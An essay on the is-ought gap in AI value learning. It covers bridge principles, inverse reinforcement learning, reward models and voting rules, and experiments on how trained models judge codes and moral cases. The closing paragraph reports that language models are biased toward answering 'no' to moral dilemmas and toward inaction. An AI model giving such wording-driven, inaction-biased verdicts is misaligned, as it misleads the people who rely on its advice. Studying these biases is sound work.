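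This is good advice about when to state a bridge principle, but it undermines Hume's law less than Magnus and Mandle suggest. They argue against Ronald Dworkin, who considered the inference from "Jack is in great pain and you could easily help him" to "you have a duty to help him". Dworkin claimed that this inference needs "a hidden premise or an assumption about the nature of good moral reasoning", and that the premise or assumption must have moral force. A rule for inferring duties from facts is an assumption about good moral reasoning, so Dworkin could accept everything Magnus and Mandle say about rules. Schurz could accept it too, because his theorem is about deduction. If the rule is as risky as the premise, a farmer who rejects one has the same reason to reject the other.

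It follows that one can't show that a person or a machine has no bridge principle just by searching its premises for an "ought".

### Norms behind the forecast

The forecast may itself depend on value judgements. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make such judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis. The evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide when it is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

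Suppose the engineer can report only "flood" or "no flood", and the probability of a flood is 0.1 if the gates stay shut. An engineer who reports "flood" whenever the probability is above 0.05 will do so here, but one who uses a threshold of 0.2 will report "no flood". As with the guardrail, each threshold reflects a view of how much worse it is to flood the town than the farmland. If the operators open the gates whenever they read "flood", the engineer has in effect made the decision for them.

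Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decisions to other people. Rudner had anticipated this and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.1 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.1. Rudner has a point, since the engineer still has to decide when to stop checking the gauges. But Jeffrey's proposal gives the engineer much less influence over the decision, because the operators can combine the number with their own view of the losses.

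Public agencies try to do something similar by having scientists assess risks and policymakers decide what to do about them. To limit the scientists' discretion, an agency may adopt guidelines, such as one to estimate toxicity from tests on male rats. Magnus and Mandle, drawing on Heather Douglas, give the example of chemicals that cause cancer in male rats through a mechanism that doesn't exist in humans. Scientists who follow the guideline for these chemicals ignore relevant evidence, while those who depart from it have to judge for themselves what is significant.

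A more ambitious argument is that every considered "is" claim depends on some "ought". If asked why the river must be rising, the engineer will mention the gauge and the calculations. That answer assumes that the gauge is working as it should and that the engineer checked the calculations as one ought to. Likewise, nobody could justifiably claim to have checked a mathematical proof without trying to read the notation correctly. But a cat can find its way around furniture without any opinion about how its eyes ought to work, so the argument is more plausible if it covers only those who can ask why their beliefs are likely to be true.

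Even so, these norms are about how to form beliefs, and they leave open what to do with those beliefs. The engineer and the farmer can both read the gauges carefully, agree that the probability is 0.1, and still disagree about the gates. A saboteur needs an accurate forecast as much as they do, because accurate beliefs help with almost any aim. Some norms of belief require action, such as cleaning a blocked gauge, but only to improve the forecast.

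One could propose a stronger norm of belief, that anyone who knows the town will flood unless the gates open ought to believe that the operators ought to open them. This norm is the engineer's bridge principle in another form, and the farmer will reject it for the same reasons. Terence Cuneo uses norms of belief differently, arguing that anyone who accepts facts about what people ought to believe should also accept moral facts, because the two are so alike. If he is right, there are facts about what the operators ought to do, but one can't learn from the comparison what those facts are.

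### Recommendations as conditionals

A machine can recommend actions without containing any sentence with "ought" in it. There is still a simple argument that it behaves as if it accepted bridge principles:

- For each description d of the situation, the system recommends exactly one action, f(d).
- For each d, write down the conditional "if d, then f(d) ought to be done."
- Someone who accepts all these conditionals and learns that d is true can infer that f(d) ought to be done.
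- This person's conclusions therefore match the system's recommendations in every situation.

The two facts in the table about supervenience give four such conditionals, one for each row. If a system gives a definite answer in every row, its answer must match either the engineer's or the farmer's in the row where saving the town would cover the fields.

The descriptions must include everything that affects the system's answer. Suppose it recommends opening the gates when the forecast is in metres, but keeping them closed when the same forecast is in feet. The conditionals must then include the units, and nobody would defend them as moral principles. If the system sometimes answers at random, there is no single f(d), and each description can only be matched with the probabilities of the different answers.

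The argument applies to very simple devices too. A float that lifts the gates when the water passes five metres behaves as if it accepted "if the water is above five metres, the gates ought to open," but also as if it accepted "if the water is above five metres, the operators usually open the gates." The function f is the same in both cases, so the float's behaviour gives no reason to choose the version with "ought". The argument shows that one can always write a list of conditionals that fits the system, but it doesn't show that the system has a moral view.

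### Whether the list has a pattern

Moral particularists would deny that such a list amounts to a principle, even if every conditional on it is true. The list resembles the enormous descriptive sentence that supervenience guarantees for any moral claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), particularists and generalists generally agree that such sentences aren't principles, because they are full of irrelevant details and don't explain why anything is right.

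Jonathan Dancy's main argument for particularism is that a fact can be a reason for an action in one situation and a reason against it in another. The fact that a remark would be funny is usually a reason to make it, but may be no reason if the remark would also be offensive. The fact that a town will flood is normally a reason to open the gates, but perhaps not if everyone left the town years ago and wants it to become a marsh. John McDowell compares moral knowledge to perception. He thinks good people know what to do in each case because of how they have learned to see situations, without needing to apply universal principles.

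Neither point rules out principles. A principle can list the circumstances in which a fact counts as a reason, as Kant arguably does when he gives weight to happiness only if pursuing it is consistent with the moral law. People can also see at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, although grammar has rules. Particularists can reply that agreement with a principle is not enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* explains that, on their view, the particular features of a case determine what is right even where a principle gives the same verdict.

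In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith responded to particularism. They describe someone who judges an act wrong because it breaks a promise, changes their mind on learning that it saved a life, and changes it back on learning that many more people died as a result. Descriptive information guides each of these judgements. People learn to make such judgements from a finite number of cases and then apply what they have learned to new ones. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that nobody could learn this if right actions had no descriptive pattern in common. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, calls the claim that there is no such pattern the shapeless thesis, and offers a limited defence of it.

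Arithmetic supports part of the argument. Ten yes-or-no facts allow 1,024 different descriptions. If each description has two possible answers, someone who has learned the right answer for 100 of them still has 2⁹²⁴ ways to fill in the rest. A learner who usually gets new cases right must favour some of these ways over others, and the correct answers must be of the kind the learner favours.

But the pattern doesn't have to be short. A system could store every case it has seen and recommend whatever was right in the most similar one. This would work if similar cases usually had similar answers. That is a pattern, but a full statement of what the system had learned might be as long as its list of cases. Particularists can accept a pattern of this kind. According to Smith (2006), in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, Dancy himself grants that people gain a general competence from particular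 cases, and he treats a principle that emerges from them as a reminder of how important a feature can be.

The Stanford Encyclopedia also reports a stronger claim by Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge. They think that someone who reliably judges new cases correctly must be responding to a finite number of considerations, which a finite number of other facts can strengthen or cancel in regular ways. One objection is that even wise people may go wrong in completely unfamiliar circumstances, so their skill may depend only on regularities among familiar ones. A system at the dam that has learned from fifty years of ordinary floods could have the same limitation.

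Dancy had suggested that neural networks might help to explain how people can judge without principles, and Marcello Guarini ran an early test of this idea with small networks. In work published in 2006, he trained them on short descriptions of killing and letting die, each labelled as morally acceptable or not, without giving them any principles. He concluded that a network might classify some cases in a non-trivial way without explicitly consulting principles, but that principles best explain how people revise their earlier verdicts. In later work he emphasised standards short and simple enough for people to survey, including ones that specify only what a single feature contributes. It is useful to distinguish these standards from other regularities, because a network can follow a regularity far too complicated for anyone to discuss. But Guarini's networks were tiny and covered a narrow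 range of cases, so they are better evidence that learning without stated principles is possible than that people learn this way.

### Three senses of "implicit"

People who call a bridge principle implicit in a system may mean that the system's behaviour fits the principle, that something inside the system represents it, or that the system's users are committed to it.

Fit requires only that the recommendations agree with the principle, as the float's do. Representation requires more, as a comparison of two programs shows. Both recommend whether to open the gates for each probability of a flood from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01. One looks up the answer in a list of 101 entries. The other stores the number 20, for how many times worse it is to flood the town than the farmland. It multiplies this number by the probability and recommends opening the gates if the result is greater than 1. The two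 programs give the same recommendation for every probability.

One could tell the two programs apart by changing what each one stores. Changing an entry in the list affects one recommendation, while changing the stored 20 to 5 affects fifteen, for the probabilities from 0.06 to 0.20, all in the way one would expect if the town mattered less. This is good reason to think that the stored number represents how much worse it is to flood the town. Nothing in the program with the list plays that role, though its behaviour fits the same principle.

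What people are committed to depends on what they accept. If the operators open the gates because the system recommends it, and tell the farmer that they had to, they are committed to the claim that people ought to open the gates in such a situation, whether the system is a list, a formula or a float. The farmer can ask them to defend that claim, just as the bystander could ask Nate's friend. An engineer who takes apart a saboteur's program might find a number in it that represents the value of flooding the town, but finding it doesn't commit the engineer to that value.

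It is less clear whether operators who rely on a system are committed to all its conditionals, most of which they have never seen. Suppose it recommends opening the gates while a maintenance crew is below them. If the operators refuse, they evidently accepted its recommendations only within limits they hadn't stated either.

### Acting on a recommendation

"The system recommends opening the gates" is a descriptive sentence, even if the system displays the words "you ought to open the gates". It reports what the system does, just as "Anna believes that the operators ought to open the dam" reports Anna's state of mind, and it can be true even if the recommendation is bad. To conclude that they ought to open the gates, the operators need a further premise or rule, such as "people ought to do what this system recommends, at least in cases like this one."

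They might try to support that premise with the system's record. If the system predicts floods, they can check its predictions against what the river did, but they have to check its recommendations against what people ought to have done. Suppose it has opened the gates ten times, each time saving the town and flooding the fields. The engineer will count ten successes and the farmer ten failures, so they can't use the record to decide whether to trust the system unless they already agree on whether the gates should have been opened.

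Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that knowing what we ought to do, if this is knowledge of a fact, doesn't settle what to do. On this view, operators who knew for certain that they ought to open the gates could still wonder whether to open them. One might object that anyone who wonders this hasn't fully accepted that they ought to open them. But if Clarke-Doane is right, adding a premise such as "people should do what they ought to do" wouldn't help, because the operators could accept it as one more fact and still wonder, much like Carroll's tortoise. They would have to decide, as Black thought Fischer had to.

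## Learning values from human choices: what the data leave open

The operators at the dam may not be able to say how much worse it is to flood the town than the farmland, but their past decisions are evidence about it. Suppose the records show that they opened the gates whenever the probability of losing the town was above 0.05, and otherwise kept them shut. If they were maximising expected utility, they treated losing the town as 20 times as bad as losing the farmland. An engineer could program this number into a machine without asking anyone about their values.

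Inverse reinforcement learning applies this idea more generally. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and a reward function sets how much each action earns in each situation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) points out that the reward for chess is easy to state: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Scrambling an egg has no such ready formula. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a record of what people did and looks for a reward function that would make their behaviour rational. A system can then pursue that reward in situations the record doesn't cover. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer what travellers look for in a route, and the resulting recommendations improved route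 quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

Economists use closely related methods to predict the effects of policies. One group inferred what Danish people want from their cars and concluded that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the fuel tax would make most citizens better off. The data support predictions about which cars people would buy, but calling the buyers "better off" also requires assuming that people are better off when they get more of what their choices suggest they want.

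Even the step from choices to wants is less secure than it looks, because a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. If no action earns anything, every action is as good as every other, and a perfectly rational agent might do anything at all. Researchers usually exclude this solution by assuming that people are noisily rational, which means that they choose better actions more often but not always. With two actions, a and b, the usual formula is

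P(a) = σ(Q(a) − Q(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

and Q is the total reward a person can expect after each action. A reward of zero everywhere now predicts that people choose as if by tossing a coin. Someone who chooses a about 73% of the time must value it 1 unit more than b.

### A person takes a biscuit

In this formula, people's mistakes are random, but many real mistakes are systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without assuming how rational a person is. They model the person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. They suppose that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help.

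Suppose that Anna takes a biscuit whenever someone offers her one. At least four combinations predict this:

| Planner | Reward for taking it | Reward for declining |
|---|---|---|
| Does whatever earns the most | 1 | 0 |
| Does whatever earns the least | −1 | 0 |
| Takes biscuits regardless of the reward | 0 | 0 |
| Does whatever earns the most, except when there are sweet things about | −1 | 0 |

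A machine built to maximise Anna's reward would bring her more biscuits if her reward for taking them were 1, but would hide the tin if it were −1.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour, since one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and produces the behaviour. Anna's behaviour therefore does not restrict what her reward could be. Building on an earlier theorem, they add that whatever the machine does, there is a reward for which it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

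Scientists often face several explanations of the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them, and argue as follows:

- Any planner and reward that fit Anna's behaviour contain enough information to reproduce it, so describing them cannot take much less than describing the behaviour.
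- One can turn a description of her behaviour into a planner and reward with a short extra instruction, such as "give 1 to whatever Anna would do and 0 to everything else, then maximise". The planner that minimises and the planner that ignores rewards need only slightly different instructions.
- These artificial solutions are therefore about as simple as any solution can be.
- Given any other solution, one can reverse both the planner and the sign of every reward. This also takes only a short instruction, and the behaviour stays the same.

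If the correct account of Anna is that she pursues some reward R with certain biases, then an account in which she pursues the opposite of R with the opposite biases is almost as simple. This assumes a programming language in which the extra instructions for reversing both are short. One could design a language in which the correct account is the shortest, but only by already knowing which account is correct.

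Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct account is more complex than the artificial ones, because it would have to record how strong each bias is, and this can vary irregularly. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Someone may yet find a simple theory of human error. That would remove the worry about planners that ignore rewards, but the observer would still have to choose between R and its opposite.

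Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of Hume's problem, which seems only partly right. Whether Anna wants biscuits is a descriptive question, so inferring her wishes from her behaviour doesn't cross the is-ought gap. However, the inference may already involve a norm, because calling the biscuit a lapse implies that Anna fell short of a standard of rationality. People disagree about such standards. The paper cites experiments on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate expected utility theory. The participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument.

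The theorem is only about behaviour, but looking inside Anna's head may not settle the matter either. Work that applies reinforcement learning to human decisions suggests that people represent both the reward of an outcome and the expected value of an action. Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that identifying a person's values with either representation is incomplete. A brain scan might show that the sight of a biscuit produces a strong signal of expected reward without showing whether Anna values that reward or whether it gets in the way of what she values.

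Yet people judge one another's wishes and weaknesses all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone, called normative assumptions. For example, if Anna eats a biscuit every afternoon, regrets it each time, and asks a friend to hide the tin, the friend assumes her request is a better guide to what she wants than her snacking.

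### What stronger assumptions settle

Behaviour is much more informative if we assume a particular planner. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for noisily rational agents, unlimited data would determine the reward except for two kinds of change that make no difference to what the agent does.

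One way to change a reward without changing the best plan is potential shaping. Suppose we add a bonus to Anna's reward for entering the kitchen and a matching penalty for leaving it. Over time the two cancel out, so her best plan stays the same. This works for any function Φ of the situation if we add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts a reward one step later.

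The other change concerns chance. Suppose that Anna takes biscuits unseen from a tin in which half are plain and half are chocolate, and that her behaviour shows an average reward of 1 for taking one. She would act the same way whether she gets 1 from either kind or 4 from chocolate and −2 from plain, which also averages 1.

Neither ambiguity matters while the machine acts in the environment where it learned, because the same actions are best there under all the remaining reward functions. But if someone refills the tin with only plain biscuits, the machine should offer Anna a biscuit under one reward function and keep the tin away from her under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that if actions have different consequences in the new environment, and the reward can depend on the outcome as well as the action, then for any values one assigns to those actions, some reward function that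 fits the old data produces them. Watching Anna choose from different mixtures of biscuits would resolve this ambiguity by revealing how much she likes each kind. No amount of such data would resolve Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity, because the planner that minimises the opposite reward predicts the same behaviour with every mixture.

Later work has extended these limits and tried to work within them. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for much more general sets of situations and actions. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the ambiguity comes from the model, not from any particular estimation method. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that noisily rational behaviour depends only on differences between actions, so rewards of 1 and 0 fit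 the same choices as rewards of 101 and 100. Researchers can get a unique answer by adopting a convention, such as fixing the reward for declining a biscuit at zero, but the convention, like measuring heights from sea level, adds no information about Anna.

All this assumes that the planner is correct. If the planner is wrong, the method still produces a definite reward, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that this reward need not be the agent's own. A researcher who assumed that Anna's mistakes were random would conclude that she values biscuits, and would become more confident each time she ate one and regretted it.

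Wrong assumptions about what people believe cause similar trouble. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, observes that choices reveal people's goals only relative to assumptions about how the world works, which options people had and what they knew. The operators who opened the gates at a probability of 0.05 may have thought that floods were four times as likely as the model predicted. If so, they were acting on a probability of 0.2 and valued the town at only 5 times the farmland. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) therefore studies the range of world models that an agent might have, given its behaviour, and what the agent might do in new conditions under each of them. This is more cautious than inferring a single reward from the data, and probably better when a mistake would flood a town.

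### Training on comparisons

Developers of language models mostly ask people directly which of two answers is better. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, describes this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as the current industry standard. It has three stages:

1. People see pairs of answers to the same request and choose the better one in each pair.
2. Engineers fit a reward model r, which gives every answer a score, so that the scores predict these choices as well as possible.
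3. They train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

To predict choices from scores, engineers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

This is the formula for noisily rational choice again, with scores in place of expected rewards. An answer that scores 3 points higher than another should win about 95% of comparisons between them.

One odd consequence is that people's errors help show how much worse they consider one outcome than another. An operator who compares descriptions of floods without error always prefers a dry valley to flooded farmland and flooded farmland to a flooded town, whether the town matters 5 or 20 times as much as the farmland. These comparisons give the order of the outcomes, but the decision about the gates depends on the ratio. Now suppose that the operator errs in the way the formula predicts, with every loss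 multiplied by 0.1. An operator with a ratio of 20 prefers flooded farmland to a flooded town in 87% of comparisons, and one with a ratio of 5 in 60%. One can therefore work out the ratio from the frequency of errors. Skalse and colleagues prove the general point, but stress that the inference depends heavily on the exact pattern of errors. For example, if operators take more care over questions about towns, the same calculation gives the wrong ratio.

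The third stage adds another risk, because it trains the language model towards answers that score higher than any in the limited set people judged. Some of these answers score highly because of a flaw in r, and the people who made the comparisons would not have preferred them.

### Adding up people who disagree

The Bradley-Terry model assigns each answer a single score, but the people comparing the answers may have different values. Suppose 60% of them rank three answers in the order A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins by majority rule, because 60% prefer it to both B and C.

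The Borda count is a voting rule that gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. On average, A gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points, B gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, and C gets 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so B wins under this rule.

If people compare each pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry scores that best fit the data are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The reward model therefore ranks B first, as the Borda count does, and predicts that only 42% of people prefer A to B, when 60% do. This is because the best fit matches each answer's expected number of wins to its actual number, and an answer's share of wins is its Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) establishes a general connection of this kind for hidden context, its term for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the data, such as who is judging.

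The result also depends on which comparisons the engineers ask for. If they leave out C, which nobody ranks first, the reward model scores A above B, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

Choice data can also fail to capture how strongly people feel. *Distributional Preference Learning* gives the example of a minority of low-income students who care a great deal about receiving information on Pell Grants, which help poorer Americans pay for college. Suppose that including the information is worth 10 to a fifth of the students and −1 to each of the others, who have to read past it. On average, including it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But if all the students choose the answer they prefer, 80% choose the one without the information, and the reward model scores that answer higher.

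Spizzirri objects that developers combine people's preferences by majority vote or averaging, and so suppress minorities. The students' case supports this objection, but in the example with three answers the Borda count overrules the majority. Majority rule, the Borda count and average utility reflect different views about how much each person's preference should count, and a developer who trains on pooled comparisons has in effect adopted one of them. The principle is implicit in the sense used earlier, because the system's behaviour fits the rule even if nobody at the company knows about the Borda count.

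Some researchers have used the rule openly. The Moral Machine website collected over 30 million answers to dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, and one group applied the Borda count to them. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, write out the reasoning such a system needs:

- People collectively gave the most points to saving the passenger.
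- The option with the most points is the right thing to do.
- Therefore saving the passenger is the right thing to do.

The argument is valid, and its second premise is a bridge principle. Kim and colleagues doubt that premise because voting has a poor record as a test of what is right. They mention the Pennsylvania convention that voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote. The group that applied the Borda count claimed only that its system could make credible decisions, not that those decisions would be right.

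The philosopher Iason Gabriel has argued that technical and normative choices in AI alignment are entangled. Reward models are a clear example, since engineers who choose a formula for predicting comparisons also choose a voting rule. But people can often separate these choices afterwards. Once someone works out which voting rule a formula implements, anyone can argue about that rule, and engineers can look for a formula that implements a better one.

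### Whether imitation commits a fallacy

In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), Kim, Donaldson and Hooker object more broadly to learning values from data. They distinguish "values" in the sense of what people in fact value, which can be observed, from "values" in the sense of ethical principles. Inferring the second from the first without further premises commits what they call the naturalistic fallacy, as in "Few people are honest; therefore, dishonesty is ethical."

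The best-known example Kim and colleagues give is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 to learn from conversations on Twitter. Users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it replied with similar messages, and Microsoft shut it down. Another team built a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. This worked because the pedestrians behaved well, but Kim and colleagues suggest that the same method might have produced a "demon wheelchair" on a crowded New York street.

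Someone could avoid the fallacy by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values. *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021) agrees that this premise would link the facts to a normative conclusion, but replies that one can then ask what justifies it. The earlier papers also argue that the premise is unacceptable, because most people cheat a little, whole societies have practised slavery, and even humans don't want all the values they observe in other humans.

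This second reply is much stronger than the charge of fallacy. Tay drew no conclusion about what is ethical, so it committed no fallacy. Its designers might have committed one, but only if they thought the users' messages were enough to justify the bot's. A designer who openly assumes that machines ought to copy people commits no fallacy either, but that principle is bad for moral reasons.

Kim and colleagues propose a hybrid in which ethical principles supply the norms and machine learning supplies the facts. Under one principle, a plan is ethical only if the agent can rationally believe it would still work if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. Suppose someone plans to steal a watch because they want it and can get away with it. If everyone in that position stole watches, shops would improve their security and nobody would get away with it, so the plan fails this test. Whether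 shops would do this is a factual question that a machine could learn to answer from data.

This lets people examine the bridge principle, but it doesn't always determine which one to use. Either "open the gates whenever a town will otherwise flood" or "never release water onto land without the owner's consent" would still work if every engineer followed it. Kim and colleagues also have principles about maximising utility and respecting autonomy, but the first seems to favour the engineer and the second the farmer.

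A person who prefers one answer to another may be expressing a deep conviction or a whim, going along with others, misunderstanding the options, or trying to influence the system. The recorded choice is the same in every case. Spizzirri doubts that any assumed framework can help, and argues that assuming people have a utility function and using the data only to estimate it "relocates the is-ought gap rather than crossing it", because the assumption is a disguised normative commitment.

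The reply conflates two assumptions. The first, that people have a utility function, is a descriptive claim and may well be false. Spizzirri follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in thinking that liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, so no such function could represent them all. The second, that a machine ought to maximise the function, is normative, and Spizzirri is right that estimating the function more accurately does not support it. But the purpose of a bridge principle is to state the step from facts to norms as a premise that people can dispute, and no argument from facts to norms can do more.

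Spizzirri proposes that a system's values should never be fixed, and should keep developing through exchanges with people. This would help with values that go out of date, though Spizzirri doesn't claim that it solves Hume's problem. But Tay also kept learning from the people it talked to. Spizzirri requires a system to resist manipulation, which Tay could not do. To tell manipulation from a good moral argument, however, the system would need a standard for which responses ought to change its values.

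### Reward signals as evidence

*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, an essay from an online forum, observes that people learn about their own values and revise their beliefs about them. This seems to require evidence that crosses the is-ought gap. The essay proposes that the brain treats its own reward signals as this evidence. People learn about their values from the rewards they feel, much as readers learn about Harry Potter from words on a page, though nobody can meet him.

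This is a plausible account of how Anna finds out that she values biscuits by eating one and enjoying it. But her enjoyment is evidence of what she values only if the two go together, and sometimes they don't. Many smokers enjoy cigarettes and wish they didn't. A defender of the proposal could say that smokers learn to attribute the pleasure to addiction and discount it, as the engineer would discount a faulty gauge. But the engineer can check one gauge against another, whereas a smoker who compares the pleasure of smoking with the displeasure of coughing still has to decide which to trust.

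Even reliable signals show people only what they themselves value, which doesn't settle what anyone ought to do, as the example of the saboteur's wish for a flood illustrated.

### What people would endorse on reflection

A designer could answer many of these objections with the principle that machines ought to do what people would endorse on reflection. The designer can state this bridge principle openly, without claiming to have derived it from data. It doesn't require machines to copy petty cheating, which few people would defend after thinking about it. It supports hiding the tin if Anna, on reflection, would rather not eat the biscuits. It also leaves room for people's moral views to improve, and gives weight to their judgement instead of the designer's.

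Its weakness is that "on reflection" can mean many things. Armstrong and Mindermann complain that philosophical proposals of this kind have all been underdefined and disputed, and they cite evidence that the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values. Spizzirri adds that philosophers who derive morality from a procedure of rational reflection disagree radically about its results. A designer therefore has to decide how long people would reflect, what they would know and whom they would talk to. Some of these decisions are easy to defend, since hardly anyone thinks people reflect better with false information than with true. Others are harder, such as whether to count the conclusions of someone who reflects carefully and still endorses cruelty.

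These difficulties make the principle incomplete but don't show that it is wrong, and it is easier to defend than the rule of copying what people do. Observation can also help to apply it, because people sometimes reflect and we can see what they conclude. The principle gives no answer if the engineer and the farmer still disagree about the gates however long they reflect. Designers would then have to add a rule for combining people's views, such as majority rule or the Borda count. The two might find it easier to agree on a rule than on the gates, since people often accept the result of a vote they have lost. But the farmer might reject the rule too, knowing that the town has more voters.

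## What trained language models do with facts and norms

Even if the engineer and the farmer agreed on a rule, a machine would still have to apply it to particular cases. One obvious design is to train a model to recognise the facts that the rule mentions, then use ordinary program code to draw the conclusion. The bridge principle is explicit, and the model deals only with facts. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this design in *Judging facts, judging norms* and found that it does not reproduce the verdicts people reach when they apply the same rule themselves.

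### Judging facts and judging violations

The researchers made up four simple codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a pet code for an apartment building, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. They collected 2,000 images or short texts for each code, and 20 people judged each item in each of two conditions.

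People in the descriptive condition said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the code. The researchers counted a violation if a person answered "yes" for any feature. People in the normative condition read the code, said whether the object violated it, and then selected the features that justified their answer.

People found fewer violations when they judged violations directly, although the two methods would give the same verdicts if everyone applied the code as written. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. The two groups of 20 differed statistically significantly on 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. The gap was usually larger for objects that people disagreed about anyway.

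This is odd because "this dog violates the building's code" is, in one sense, a descriptive sentence. Like a claim about what the dam's licence requires, it can be true even if nobody has any reason to respect the code. Yet people seem more cautious about calling a dog "large" when a verdict about its owner depends on that description.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people may weigh mistakes differently in the two conditions. If wrongly accusing an owner is twice as bad as missing a violation, someone who is 60% confident that a dog counts as large can sensibly call it large and still deny that it violates the code. As with Rudner's scientists, the answer depends on a confidence threshold that isn't in the written code.

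The researchers ruled out some other explanations. A third group judged the features after learning what the judgements were about, for example that the dogs should suit small indoor spaces, and its answers still differed from the direct verdicts. Asking for the reasons before the verdict made no significant difference, nor did asking about compliance instead of violation. But the form of the questions may explain part of the gap. A person answering three separate questions could carelessly say "yes" to any of them, and one "yes" is enough for a violation. If people made this mistake 5% of the time on each question, about 14% of harmless objects would be counted as violations. People also picked 11 of the 12 features less often in the normative condition, but there they were choosing reasons for a verdict they had already given.

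The gap also appeared in trained models. The researchers trained image and text classifiers on either the factual labels or people's direct verdicts, then tested them against the direct verdicts. Models trained on the factual labels were less accurate and found too many violations. The loss of accuracy was about the same as from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data. For the forum comments, switching to direct verdicts improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with only 2.1% from switching to a much larger model.

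A model trained on direct verdicts therefore learns a leniency that nobody wrote down. This leniency is an implicit principle in the sense of fit, since the model's answers agree with how people apply the code. The experiment doesn't show that anything inside the model represents the harm of a false accusation. It also used only online workers and invented codes with vague features. The gap would presumably be smaller for a code with a precise rule, such as a ban on dogs above 20 kilograms.

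### Moral verdicts learned from examples

The judges in that experiment had a code in front of them, but the Delphi system had to learn moral judgement without one. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025) describes the system, a language model that Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained on a large collection of human moral judgements. In October 2021 they put a demonstration online, where anyone could type in an action or situation and receive a verdict. According to Nautilus, Delphi rated "being adopted" as okay, "becoming a robot" as bad and "becoming a cyborg" as acceptable.

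One could defend the last two verdicts together, because a cyborg is still partly human. But a verdict without reasons doesn't show whether Delphi had learned a distinction like this or whether the two words had merely appeared in different contexts in its training data. A list of conditionals that fits Delphi's behaviour would include both verdicts, but it wouldn't show which of them followed from a principle and which were accidental.

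Critics also asked whose morality Delphi had learned. A model trained on the judgements of hired annotators tends to reproduce their views, and it isn't obvious that other people should want that. Some critics thought researchers should stop trying to compute moral verdicts on arbitrary text and work instead on particular uses of language technology, where the people affected can hold someone to account. The first objection matters more here, because anyone who acts on Delphi's verdicts has to supply the premise that the annotators are right.

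Better agreement with human verdicts wouldn't settle what a model has learned either. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and found that the evaluations mainly test whether models match human judgements about curated scenarios. The writer of a curated scenario has already chosen which facts to mention, so the model doesn't have to pick them out itself. In one comparison, six leading models generally did better than non-expert people on such scenarios, but worse when the researchers buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. An operator at the dam would also have to pick out the fact that matters, which may be one line about a maintenance crew in a long log.

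The wording of a moral question can affect a language model's answer as much as the content does. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in 2025 that most of the language models they tested were biased towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, while the people in their study were not. Such a model may advise against opening the gates when asked whether to open them, and against keeping them shut when asked whether to keep them shut. The researchers also found that the models favoured inaction over action more strongly than people did.

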